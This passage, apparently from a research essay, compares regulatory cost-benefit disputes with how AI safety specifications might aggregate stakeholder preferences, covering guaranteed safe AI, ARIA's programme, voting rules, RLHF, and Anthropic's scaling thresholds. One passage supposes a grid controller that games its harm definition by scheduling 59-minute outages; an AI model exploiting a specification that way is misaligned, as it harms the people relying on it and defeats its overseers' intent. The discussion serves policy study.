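The ruling keeps costs out of EPA's legal reasoning, but politicians can still weigh them. In September 2011 President Obama asked EPA to withdraw a stricter ozone limit, citing the need to reduce regulatory burdens, and Sunstein's office returned the draft.

In *Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009), a case about cooling water, the Supreme Court allowed but did not require EPA to use cost-benefit analysis. Congress had told EPA to require the best technology for protecting fish and other aquatic life but had not mentioned cost-benefit analysis.

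### Asbestos and the burden of calculating

EPA started work on asbestos, a fibre that causes lung cancer, in 1979 and banned nearly all products containing it in 1989. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting, for $450 million to $800 million, which is about $3 million to $5.4 million per discounted life. The cost per life varied widely between products. The ban on asbestos pipe would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million each.

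In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent EPA's asbestos ban back to the agency. EPA had compared a total ban only with no further regulation, although the statute required it to choose the least burdensome adequate measure. The judges wanted EPA to estimate the costs and benefits of intermediate measures, such as warning labels and stricter workplace controls. They also criticised EPA for ignoring the dangers of substitutes, some of which were known carcinogens, and for discounting benefits from the year of exposure rather than the year of illness.

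EPA had also counted lives saved only up to the year 2000 and treated all later ones as unquantified benefits that justified the high cost of banning items like pipe. The court rejected the rule partly for this reason, saying that unquantified benefits may tip the balance in close cases but are not a "trump card". This was a fair criticism of the method, but a longer count would have strengthened the case for the ban, because a worker who started at 20 would still have been at risk more than 30 years after EPA's count stopped.

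Asbestos stayed on sale because of the missing calculations. According to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*, the surviving part of the rule was mainly a ban on new uses. Rothschild (2024) writes that EPA never again tried to prohibit a chemical's use under that authority. In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" test and told EPA to judge whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable without considering costs. In 2024 EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still imported.

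### Company boards and power plants

The SEC case shows how companies can use their own research. In 2010 the commission voted three to two to require companies to list shareholders' board candidates on company ballots. Shareholders qualified if they held at least 3 percent of the votes and had owned their shares for three years. The Business Roundtable, which represents large companies, and the Chamber of Commerce, which represents business generally, sued.

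In *Bus. Roundtable v. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n* (2011), the D.C. Circuit struck down the SEC's rule because the agency had not adequately assessed its economic effects. The SEC had guessed that boards might not spend much to oppose outside candidates. The Chamber of Commerce had submitted figures showing that recent contests cost larger companies $4 million to $14 million and smaller ones $800,000 to $3 million, and the judges faulted the SEC for neither using such evidence nor making its own estimate. Another commenter cited a study by a consultant and a Yale law professor, who found that companies did 19 to 40 percent worse than their peers in the two years after dissidents won seats. The SEC had dismissed such studies and relied on two others that the judges found unpersuasive.

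Congress had told the SEC to consider economic effects but had not required it to prove that benefits exceed costs. Legal critics accused the court of demanding more evidence than an agency can have about an untried reform. That criticism is fair on the benefits, since the SEC was predicting how a new procedure would change boards, but it is weaker on the costs, because the SEC had figures and declined to make any estimate.

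In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court considered whether EPA could ignore costs when deciding to regulate mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. EPA put the cost at $9.6 billion a year and the priced benefits of reducing the toxic emissions at $4 million to $6 million. The equipment needed to comply would also cut fine particles and sulphur dioxide, which raised the total benefits to between $37 billion and $90 billion. EPA had done this analysis because of the executive order but said that the analysis played no part in its decision.

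Five justices held that EPA had to consider costs. They did not require a formal analysis that puts a price on every effect, and they did not decide whether EPA could count reductions in other pollutants. Justice Kagan, in dissent, agreed that ignoring costs altogether would be unreasonable, but thought EPA had considered them enough when it set the emission limits. EPA then had to decide again whether regulation was justified. It said yes in 2016, no in 2020 and yes in 2023. The weight given to reductions in other pollutants contributed to the reversals, because without them the costs are at least 1,600 times the benefits that were given a dollar value.

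These decisions make it risky for an agency to calculate badly, whichever side the agency favours. In 2020, for example, a federal judge in California rejected the first Trump administration's repeal of limits on methane leaks, partly because officials had counted climate damage only within the United States. But a new rule needs a complete analysis to survive a court challenge, and an agency that never proposes a rule rarely has to defend its arithmetic.

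### Whether analysis changes decisions

Most of the evidence up to 2008 that Hahn and Tetlock reviewed came from scorecards, in which researchers check whether an agency's analysis contains certain items. Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley scored 74 American environmental analyses on 76 items. The analyses contained an average of 30.0 items up to 1990 and 30.5 afterwards, and 69 percent gave no figure for net benefits. In Europe, Andrea Renda scored the European Commission's first 70 impact assessments. Only 13 percent gave a best estimate of net benefits, close to the 12 percent in the American sample, and the European assessments did worse on the other items.

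Scorecards show only whether an analysis is complete, so Hahn and Tetlock looked at results to see whether anybody acted on the analysis. Of 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 with substantial monetized costs and benefits, 14 would probably have failed a cost-benefit test on the agencies' own numbers. The costs of those 14 exceeded their benefits by about $2.8 billion a year. Hahn and Tetlock called the link between analysis and decisions "tenuous" and found "no strong support" for a significant general effect.

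Later studies mostly agree. For *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, nine researchers scored the major rules that agencies proposed that year from 0 to 5 on each of several criteria. The sample was not limited to health and safety rules. The researchers chose proposed rather than final rules because analysis has the best chance of changing a decision early on. Average quality was not high, though somewhat better than in earlier scorecards. Only a minority of the rules showed signs that the agency had used the analysis for an important decision.

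Shapiro and Morrall (2012), in *The triumph of regulatory politics*, compared 109 major rules from 2000 to 2009. They found little connection between the amount of information in a rule's analysis and the rule's net benefits. Net benefits were highest for rules that attracted few public comments and were not issued at the end of a presidency. Politics may have overridden the analysis of the controversial rules, but rules with small net benefits may also attract the most controversy. The net benefits are also the agencies' own estimates, so an agency that exaggerates them looks better in the data.

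All these studies cover only rules that agencies published. If an official drops a bad idea after seeing the first estimates, the case never enters the sample, so the studies could miss an important effect. The petrol case shows that an analysis can change a decision, but one case cannot establish how often that happens.

In *Appreciating the Politics Inside Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Shapiro and John Morrall, who both worked at OIRA, recommend making the process as transparent as possible and insulating the analysis from politics as far as the law allows. Transparency would partly answer the charge of technocracy, but insulation would strengthen it, because analysts choose weights as well as assessing facts, and voters could no longer influence that choice.

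### Budgets that count only costs

Gould (2023) argues that both American parties have reasons to keep cost-benefit requirements, so they fight over which rules to cover, whose gains to count, and how to treat the future and the poor. President Trump has gone further by adding a limit on regulation that applies regardless of gains.

In 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to identify two existing rules for repeal for each new rule, and to keep the total cost of new rules, minus savings from repeals, at or below zero. His order of 31 January 2025 raised the number of repeals to ten and required a total cost "significantly less than zero" for that fiscal year (Federal Register). From the following year, the head of OMB sets a cost allowance for each agency, which may require the agency to cut costs. The 2025 order uses the word "benefit" only in the standard clause saying that it creates no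 legal rights.

Suppose a new rule would cost companies $100 million a year and prevent $500 million of harm. To stay within a cap on regulatory costs, the agency repeals ten old rules that together also cost $100 million. If those rules prevented only $20 million of harm, the swap leaves the public $480 million better off. If they prevented $600 million of harm, it leaves the public $100 million worse off. Both swaps comply with the cap because it counts only what rules cost, not the harm they prevent.

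Supporters of such budgets can reply that agencies rarely revisit old rules, and that private companies bear costs that never appear in the government's accounts. A limit forces officials to set priorities, as a fixed budget does for the NHS. Britain adopted a "one in, one out" policy for similar reasons in 2011. But NICE also compares what each pound buys. Officials could likewise spend their allowance on the rules with the most benefit per dollar, but the order doesn't direct them to, and an agency can meet its target fastest by repealing expensive rules, however many deaths they prevent.

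Analysts still have to estimate benefits under the reinstated Circular A-4, but the cap doesn't count them. *Office of Management and Budget*, a page from Rutgers University's Bloustein School, makes a similar complaint about Trump's first term, saying that officials replaced cost-benefit analysis with "cost analysis".

The head of OMB also decides how agencies measure costs and which rules are exempt, and must exempt any rule if the president's chief of staff or the deputy chief for policy asks. *President Trump's Executive Order Seeks to Reduce Federal Regulation* (2025), a summary by the law firm Sidley, describes two failed lawsuits against the 2017 order, one by the campaign group Public Citizen and one by several states. Judges dismissed both because the plaintiffs could not show that the order had delayed or repealed a particular rule. A company that objects to a new rule can show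 the court what it will have to pay, but people who would have gained from an abandoned rule must first prove that it would exist without the order.

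## How AI safety specifications would be aggregated

President Trump's regulatory budgets cap what rules may cost, regardless of how much harm the rules prevent. An AI safety specification usually caps the probability of harm instead. Writing that cap requires deciding which outcomes count as harm, how different harms compare and how much risk is acceptable. If the people affected disagree, it also requires choosing a rule for aggregating their judgments.

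### Checking an AI system against a specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that tests cannot give strong assurance about a powerful AI system, because testers may miss the input that makes it fail. Its framework, guaranteed safe AI, combines a safety specification with a world model and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier is a program that uses this model to check the system against the specification. It produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can audit.

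Suppose an AI controller runs a regional power grid. The world model covers power stations, cables, weather and demand. The specification might be:

P(the controller's actions cut off a hospital within a year) ≤ 1 in 10,000

The verifier would have to show that the controller meets the specification for every starting condition in the model. If it couldn't, the operators would keep the controller switched off or fall back on a simpler one that passes.

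The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple correction for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a system that passes is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an ε of 1 in 100,000 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 99 percent. That leaves up to a 1 percent chance that the system is unsafe, a hundred times the ceiling in the grid example, so a strict ceiling is of little use without a very accurate model.

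Engineers already write and verify specifications for narrow systems, such as robots that must avoid collisions. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, concludes that such methods are not yet common or practical for the most capable AI systems. Aggregated specifications for those systems are therefore still a proposal.

### Three value judgements

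Dalrymple and colleagues admit that "harm" is vague and that people will disagree about edge cases. The baseline for measuring harm is also a choice. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for a British research programme, suggests limiting the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. If the grid controller prevented ten deaths a year from blackouts and caused two others, a cost-benefit analyst would credit it with saving eight lives, but Dalrymple's specification would count only the two deaths. Many people would accept this, because they think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. It is still a moral position, and a reader who saw only the probability limit would not notice it.

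Designers also have to compare harms. To keep a hospital supplied, the controller may have to cut off a factory or a thousand homes. Designers could rank the harms without weighting them. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues mention a "rulebook", a set of rules in which some take priority over others. But under a strict ranking, the system would accept any amount of a lesser harm to avoid the slightest risk of a greater one. Congress took a similar position when it told EPA to set air quality limits without considering costs.

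The last judgement is how much risk to allow. The nuclear and aviation industries use societal risk curves, which show how often accidents may kill at least a given number of people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has regarded the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The slope of the curve determines how much weight deaths in large accidents get compared with deaths in small ones. If accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, deaths in large and small accidents count about equally. If such accidents must be a hundred times rarer, as under Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants, a death in a large accident counts for more.

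A ceiling also differs from net benefits, which a regulator tries to maximise. Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it is not under pressure to keep raising a score. The drawback is that the specification gives no incentive to make a system safer once it is just below the ceiling.

### ARIA's research on aggregation

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, set aside £59 million for Dalrymple's programme. Its £3.4 million call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), invited social scientists, lawyers and others to work on how society should set the specifications. ARIA wanted procedures for representative groups to deliberate about acceptable risk, and "quantitative bargaining solutions" for differences that deliberation could not resolve. It also asked how to draw up societal risk curves for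 AI.

Another request was for a way to merge several stakeholders' demands into one score for each trajectory, or possible course of events. One stakeholder might want the grid controller to restore power within an hour without overloading any cable, while another might care only that no hospital loses power. The score would rank every trajectory by how well it meets both demands, so it would have to include a rate of exchange between them.

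ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page names six funded teams, which work on AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI developers, privacy in safety checks, public deliberation about specifications, and the aggregation of safety preferences. Markus Brill, a computer scientist, leads the aggregation project. Joe Edelman, who co-leads the work on models of society, is sceptical of adding up preferences at all. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that preference rankings and utility functions cannot distinguish a lasting value from a passing want, which is close to Sagoff's complaint about pricing convictions.

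The programme has changed course since it funded these teams. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for the programme because commercial models were improving faster than he had expected. Ammann, the current director, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It moves the £18 million for specialised AI to software tools for modelling and verification, starts with cybersecurity, and runs until the end of 2027. Ammann still lists collecting and aggregating preferences as an open challenge. Cybersecurity will do little to test this, because people rarely disagree that a firewall should keep intruders out.

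### Two stakeholders and three policies

Suppose the grid's operators must decide how much spare capacity the controller keeps. Factories want a small reserve because it makes power cheaper. Residents, some of whom rely on medical equipment at home, want a larger one. Each side scores three policies by how much better each is than the present system, which scores 0.

| Policy | Factories | Residents | Sum | Product | Lower score |
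|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reserve | 90 | 20 | 110 | 1,800 | 20 |
| Medium reserve | 60 | 45 | 105 | 2,700 | 45 |
| Large reserve | 48 | 50 | 98 | 2,400 | 48 |

A utilitarian adds the scores and chooses the small reserve. Under Nash bargaining, which John Nash proposed in 1950, the designer multiplies each side's gain over what it would get without an agreement. This leads to the medium reserve. A maximin rule selects the large reserve, because it gives the best result to whoever does worst. The scores are the same in all three cases, so the amount of spare capacity the region gets depends only on the rule.

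Now suppose the residents feel exactly as before but double all their scores.

| Policy | Factories | Residents | Sum | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reserve | 90 | 40 | 130 | 3,600 | 40 |
| Medium reserve | 60 | 90 | 150 | 5,400 | 60 |
| Large reserve | 48 | 100 | 148 | 4,800 | 48 |

The medium reserve now has the highest sum, and also wins under maximin. Any multiplier above 1.2 changes the sum's result, and above 2.4 the large reserve has the highest sum. Doubling the residents' scores is the same as giving them a weight of 2, much like the implicit weights in a sum of money. The result under the Nash product does not change, because every product doubles.

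Designers could require everyone to score their worst option 0 and their best 100. That would stop people from choosing their own scale, but it would assume that the difference between best and worst matters equally to everyone. A resident whose ventilator might stop would count the same as a company that might lose a day's profit. The QALY makes a similar assumption by giving a year of full health the value 1 for everyone.

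Nash's method avoids the problem of scale but favors people who would do well without an agreement. If the factories had their own generators and would score 40 without an agreement, their gains from the three policies would be 50, 20 and 8. The products would be 1,000, 900 and 400, so the method would choose the small reserve. This is troubling in a safety rule because the people most exposed to a risk would often fare worst without an agreement.

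The best-known argument for adding up individual utilities is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. He proved that if society's preferences about risky options are consistent, and society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then it must rank the options by a weighted sum of those utilities. The theorem does not supply the weights, and the grid's stakeholders disagree about them.

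### Preventing exaggeration and protecting minorities

Residents who expect the operators to add up scores have a reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies methods under which nobody gains by misreporting. In one, people vote on each question the AI will face and cannot say how strongly they feel. In another, the designers pick one participant at random and follow that person's preferences. Both methods remove the incentive to exaggerate by ignoring how strongly people feel, which the scores were collected to measure.

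Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise the sum while limiting the harm to any person or group. Requiring every side in the original table to score at least 30 rules out the small reserve, leaving the medium reserve with the highest sum. The researchers assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of a fixed set of features. They illustrate the methods with people's actual preferences about kidney allocation, food charity, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

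Brill is a co-author of a different approach. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, do not pick a single winner. They ask which options society should rule out, and leave the choice among the rest to someone else. An option can fail because too few people consent to it, because a clearly better one exists, or because it imposes too much on a minority. For minority protection, they adapt a rule by the economist Hervé Moulin. A group can block an option if none of its members consents to it and all of them prefer more than this share of the options to it:

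1 − (size of group ÷ number of people)

If 31 of 100 people rank the same three of ten options at the bottom and consent to none of them, they can block all three. In the grid example, if the two sides have equal weight and each rejects its worst policy, the residents block the small reserve and the factories block the large one, which leaves the medium reserve. Doubling the scores would not change the result, because the rule uses only rankings and consent.

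Whoever writes the list of options can manipulate the rule. Suppose the operators split the small reserve into three nearly identical versions, so that there are five policies. The residents could then block at most two of the three. If the factories consented to neither the medium nor the large reserve, they could block both, leaving only some version of the small reserve.

Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five datasets, including political elections and ethical judgements about AI. Rules that could violate one of their principles in theory also did so in the data. Their recommended version makes it harder for a minority to block an option that many people support. Society may also consent to none of the options, which for an AI system could mean that nobody should deploy it.

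### Aggregation already in use

Chatbot developers already aggregate preferences, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a program learns to score answers by predicting which ones people will prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when people disagree for reasons missing from the program's data, its scores rank the answers by Borda count, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to each alternative, added up over all the alternatives.

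Suppose 100 people rank three responses to a question about a dangerous medicine: a refusal, a cautious answer and a full answer. Sixty rank them in that order. The other forty rank the cautious answer first, the full answer second and the refusal last.

| Answer | Share preferring it to the other two | Borda count | Count without the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.6 and 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
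| Cautious | 0.4 and 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Full | 0.4 and 0.0 | 0.4 | |

The cautious answer wins, although most people prefer a refusal. If the developer leaves the full answer out of the comparisons, the refusal wins. A developer can therefore change the chatbot's behaviour just by changing which answers people see.

The Borda count is an acceptable rule in itself and leads to a reasonable compromise in this example, but developers adopted it without deciding to. It also gives every comparison the same weight, however much is at stake for the person making it. Siththaranjan and co-authors imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about grants for poor students, so training would make the chatbot mention the grants less often, which would hurt the students who need them most.

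Developers also write down how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution. These documents resemble the ranked rules for self-driving cars, except that they are in ordinary language and an AI model interprets them. That puts them at level 2 in the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, which runs from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete formal account of everything people might want).

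The companies have sometimes asked the public for help. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online tool that sorts people into groups with similar opinions. To find common ground, Polis multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with a statement. A statement supported by 90 percent of one group and 20 percent of another scores 0.18, while one supported by 60 percent of each scores 0.36. As with Nash's product, strong support in one group does not make up for opposition in another. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles, about half of which overlapped with its own, but kept its standard constitution.

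OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it had asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers. It changed the Model Spec where it accepted their criticism and kept its own position elsewhere. In both projects, the company decided whom to ask and what to do with the answers. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues argue that the public should have a say at every stage, starting with whether to build a system at all. They also want a democratic body, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to decide how much weight each stakeholder group gets.

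### Exchange rates between lives

Trained models can contain weights that nobody chose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries. For each kind of outcome, they fitted a curve to the choices:

utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for one of them, one life there has the same utility as ten in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. This method gives OpenAI's GPT-4o an exchange rate of about ten American lives to one Japanese life. Economists infer the value of a statistical life from workers' choices in much the same way, but those workers are choosing for themselves.

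*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, questioned such findings. It showed that the preferences models express change with the format of the question, and that models often choose a neutral answer when they can. A survey that forces a choice will produce an exchange rate whether or not the model has a stable one, just as a survey that allowed no refusals would have made Sagoff's respondents put a price on the environment.

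That criticism weakens the claim that GPT-4o has fixed values, but it is less reassuring when a system cannot stay neutral. A grid controller that must cut off one of two towns will favour one of them, and its designers would want to know which. A better test would use decisions like those the system will make. The issue also affects formal specifications, because Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to draft them and to learn concepts that people find hard to define.

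### Regulatory counterparts

| Part | In regulation | In an AI specification |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Wages, surveys of willingness to pay, health interviews | Comparisons of answers, scores, votes, deliberation |
| Common unit | Dollars or QALYs | Scores, or the probability of a defined harm |
| Weights | Income and severity weights | Scales, group weights, the mix of people consulted |
| Options | Chosen by officials who draft the rule | Chosen by designers |
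| Aggregation rule | Sum of gains and losses | Sum, product, lowest score, Borda count or veto |
| Limit | Benefits that justify costs, or a price per QALY | Ceiling on probability, or a societal risk curve |
| Effects without a number | Described in the assessment | Ignored unless the designers write them in |
| Control | Agency heads, OIRA, ministers and courts | Developers, operators and whoever approves deployment |

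Specification designers can choose from more aggregation rules than regulators have used, and they can ask people directly about the decision at hand. But they cannot avoid the split between consumer and citizen preferences. A chatbot user who rates an answer is closer to a consumer, while a Polis participant is closer to a citizen. The self-driving car surveys, in which people approved of cars they did not want to buy, suggest that consumer and citizen preferences could lead to different specifications.

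The largest difference is that a computer executes a specification, whereas most impact assessments only advise. A verifier cannot exercise discretion as EPA did with arsenic, and a controller may act on the verifier's approval many times an hour without anyone reading the result. Dalrymple's original plan kept people in charge of "go/no-go decisions" about deployment, and operators could also switch a system off. Those powers apply to the whole system, so they are a poor substitute for an official's freedom to make an exception in a single case.

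Some regulatory decisions follow almost automatically from a calculation. The Corps of Engineers had to apply the 1936 cost-benefit test, and NICE's committees rarely approve a drug far above their cost-effectiveness limit. But the Corps could still lobby Congress, and a NICE committee can hear from patients before it decides.

An AI system may also exploit mistakes in a specification more thoroughly than companies exploit mistakes in a rule. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. If the grid's designers defined harm as a power cut of more than an hour, because shorter ones rarely hurt anyone, a controller looking for the cheapest plan within the specification might schedule cuts of 59 minutes. The one-hour cut-off, which would be an imperfect way of counting harm in an impact assessment, would become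 a limit on how long the controller could leave people without power.

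## What the precedents predict for aggregated AI rules

The one-hour cut-off in the grid example is a parameter, a number or definition that somebody has to choose before a calculation can run. Officials and their opponents have fought over such choices for decades, and six patterns tend to recur. The table uses these patterns to make predictions about AI safety specifications and gives a result that would refute each one.

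| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Opponents argue about inputs, weights and limits more than about whether to aggregate at all | Most objections to a specification in use still target aggregation itself |
| Designers stop counting groups of people differently once those people notice, even if evidence supports the difference | A designer publishes unequal weights, faces organised protest and keeps them |
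| Limits stay fixed for years, gather exceptions and then move in a political bargain | Limits move regularly by a published method |
| Weights and limits change when control changes hands | They survive several changes of government or company leadership |
| Harms that are hard to measure end up counting for almost nothing | Designers leave a costly safety margin for such harms and keep it |
| Legislatures and courts add prohibitions that no total can override | Lawmakers let designers trade any harm for enough benefit |

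No developer is known to use a formally aggregated specification for its most capable models, so nobody can test these predictions directly. The closest evidence comes from developers' safety thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which they say they will need stronger safeguards. These thresholds can show how developers treat a limit under pressure, but they can't show how stakeholders react to weights, because companies set them without combining the public's preferences.

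### Arguments about parameters

An opponent who cannot abolish a formula can often get the same result by changing one input. The fight over Clear Skies centred on a 37 percent discount, and the fight over Circular A-4 centred on discount rates and income weights. Cost-benefit analysis survived both. This prediction has the most support, but there are exceptions, such as the disability groups that attacked the QALY as a whole, probably because they did not think any choice of scores would treat them fairly.

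Anthropic's thresholds have produced a similar argument. The company first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could make models improve faster than safeguards do. Anthropic added it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and went back to a single threshold in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a model meets the February threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

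Readers asked whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic (2026) answered that it meant the rate of progress. In July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) revised the threshold again to settle how it applies when progress is steady. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady. The tools have doubled the rate compared with what it would have been, but under the July wording the company has not crossed the threshold.

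In November METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks, reported on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes the threshold of 2, so the estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic crossed it. Employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If Anthropic had chosen productivity as its measure in April, those answers would put it far over the threshold, although they come from informal polls and interviews.

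METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying the threshold looked already crossed, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Both sides agreed that there should be a threshold but disagreed about what counted as crossing it. This fits the prediction, though it is one dispute among specialists.

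### Differences between groups of people

When a published rule counts some people for less than others, those people have a clear grievance, while the people who gain may never hear of it. A technical defence rarely helps because the objection is usually moral. EPA abandoned its lower value for the lives of people over 70, although the better wage data supported a similar cut.

The prediction holds less well in Britain. NICE still gives extra weight to severe illness and counts a year in poor health for less than a year in good health. Anyone may become severely ill, and few people resent extra help for the dying. The precedents are therefore strong evidence about weights that count an identifiable group for less, but weak evidence about weights that give sick people more.

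Officials can also reintroduce a difference where fewer people will see it. EPA's later climate figures reduced the value assigned to a 70-year-old's death more than the 2002 analysis did, without comparable protests. An AI developer could also reintroduce a difference through its choice of whom to consult.

There is almost no evidence from AI yet to test these predictions. The unequal exchange rates between nationalities that researchers reported in GPT-4o were not a designer's published choice, so nobody had to defend them. Bachmann and colleagues want a democratic body to set the weights of stakeholder groups, and say those weights may need adjusting at each stage of development. They want to stop developers from overriding the public with technical arguments. A developer that followed this advice would provide the first real test.

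### Limits that gather exceptions

The body responsible for a limit can avoid blame by leaving it unchanged and granting exceptions to the groups that protest most effectively. NICE did this for two decades before the British government raised NICE's price limit in a trade deal. But the US Department of Transportation has regularly raised its value of a statistical life to keep up with prices and incomes, and few people have protested. The precedents therefore only moderately support the prediction that limits in AI rules will stay fixed while exceptions are granted, and it applies best to limits with no formula for updating them.

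Anthropic's thresholds contradict the first part of this prediction, since the company issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years. But the exceptions did grow before Anthropic dropped its main commitment. Williams and Freund write that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version required only that another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

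Anthropic nevertheless described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 the company dropped this pledge. It kept its existing safeguards but turned some stricter ones, such as security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

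Anthropic gave two main reasons. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The old policy also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny that a candid risk report will not. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word. Anthropic can point to the exception, but that was in a footnote and the promise was in the opening summary, so readers had good reason to think the promise was firm.

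The sequence resembles NICE's, except that Britain got tariff-free drug exports in return for a higher limit, while Anthropic's rivals promised nothing in return for its change.

Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risk has changed and to announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind has argued that one company's security measures lose much of their value unless the rest of the field adopts them. Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic with such frameworks, and fear that some will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

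### Who holds the power

The main US discount rate changed after the presidency changed hands, and so did EPA's view of whether regulating mercury from power plants was justified. A new administration can change a parameter much more easily than a statute, and the people who set it usually know which value favours their policy. In Britain, NICE's limit outlasted the changes of government in 2010 and 2024 because a board controlled it rather than ministers. The prediction that parameters will change after elections is strong only where the winner controls them.

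At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of the directors. The company dropped its pledge without a change of leadership, so that decision doesn't confirm the prediction. It gave competition from other developers as its main reason.

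Version 3.4 makes the link to competition explicit. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts only while the company believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic were a year ahead and needed four months to improve its security, it would have to wait. If its lead shrank to a month, this promise would no longer require it to wait.

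Later that year, Anthropic did delay pretraining, the first large stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a 30 November essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The decision counts against the view that a company without a pledge will never pause. But critics such as Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, point out that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough.

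Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. According to Tech Trenches, the company had warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Whether Anthropic keeps its thresholds under pressure from shareholders will test the prediction better than anything has so far.

### Harms that are hard to measure

Officials who compare only totals treat a missing estimate as zero, because the total leaves it out. EPA's turbine rule is the clearest case. EPA's arsenic rule is a counterexample, because the Administrator let harms that had no dollar estimate decide the outcome. A verification program can't make that kind of judgment, so formal specifications should be even more likely to treat missing estimates as zero.

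Developers' frameworks give it some support. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because progress there is easier to assess. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI made measurability one of its criteria for tracking a risk. It moved several risks that did not yet meet all the criteria into a separate research category, which is better than ignoring them, but it set no thresholds for them.

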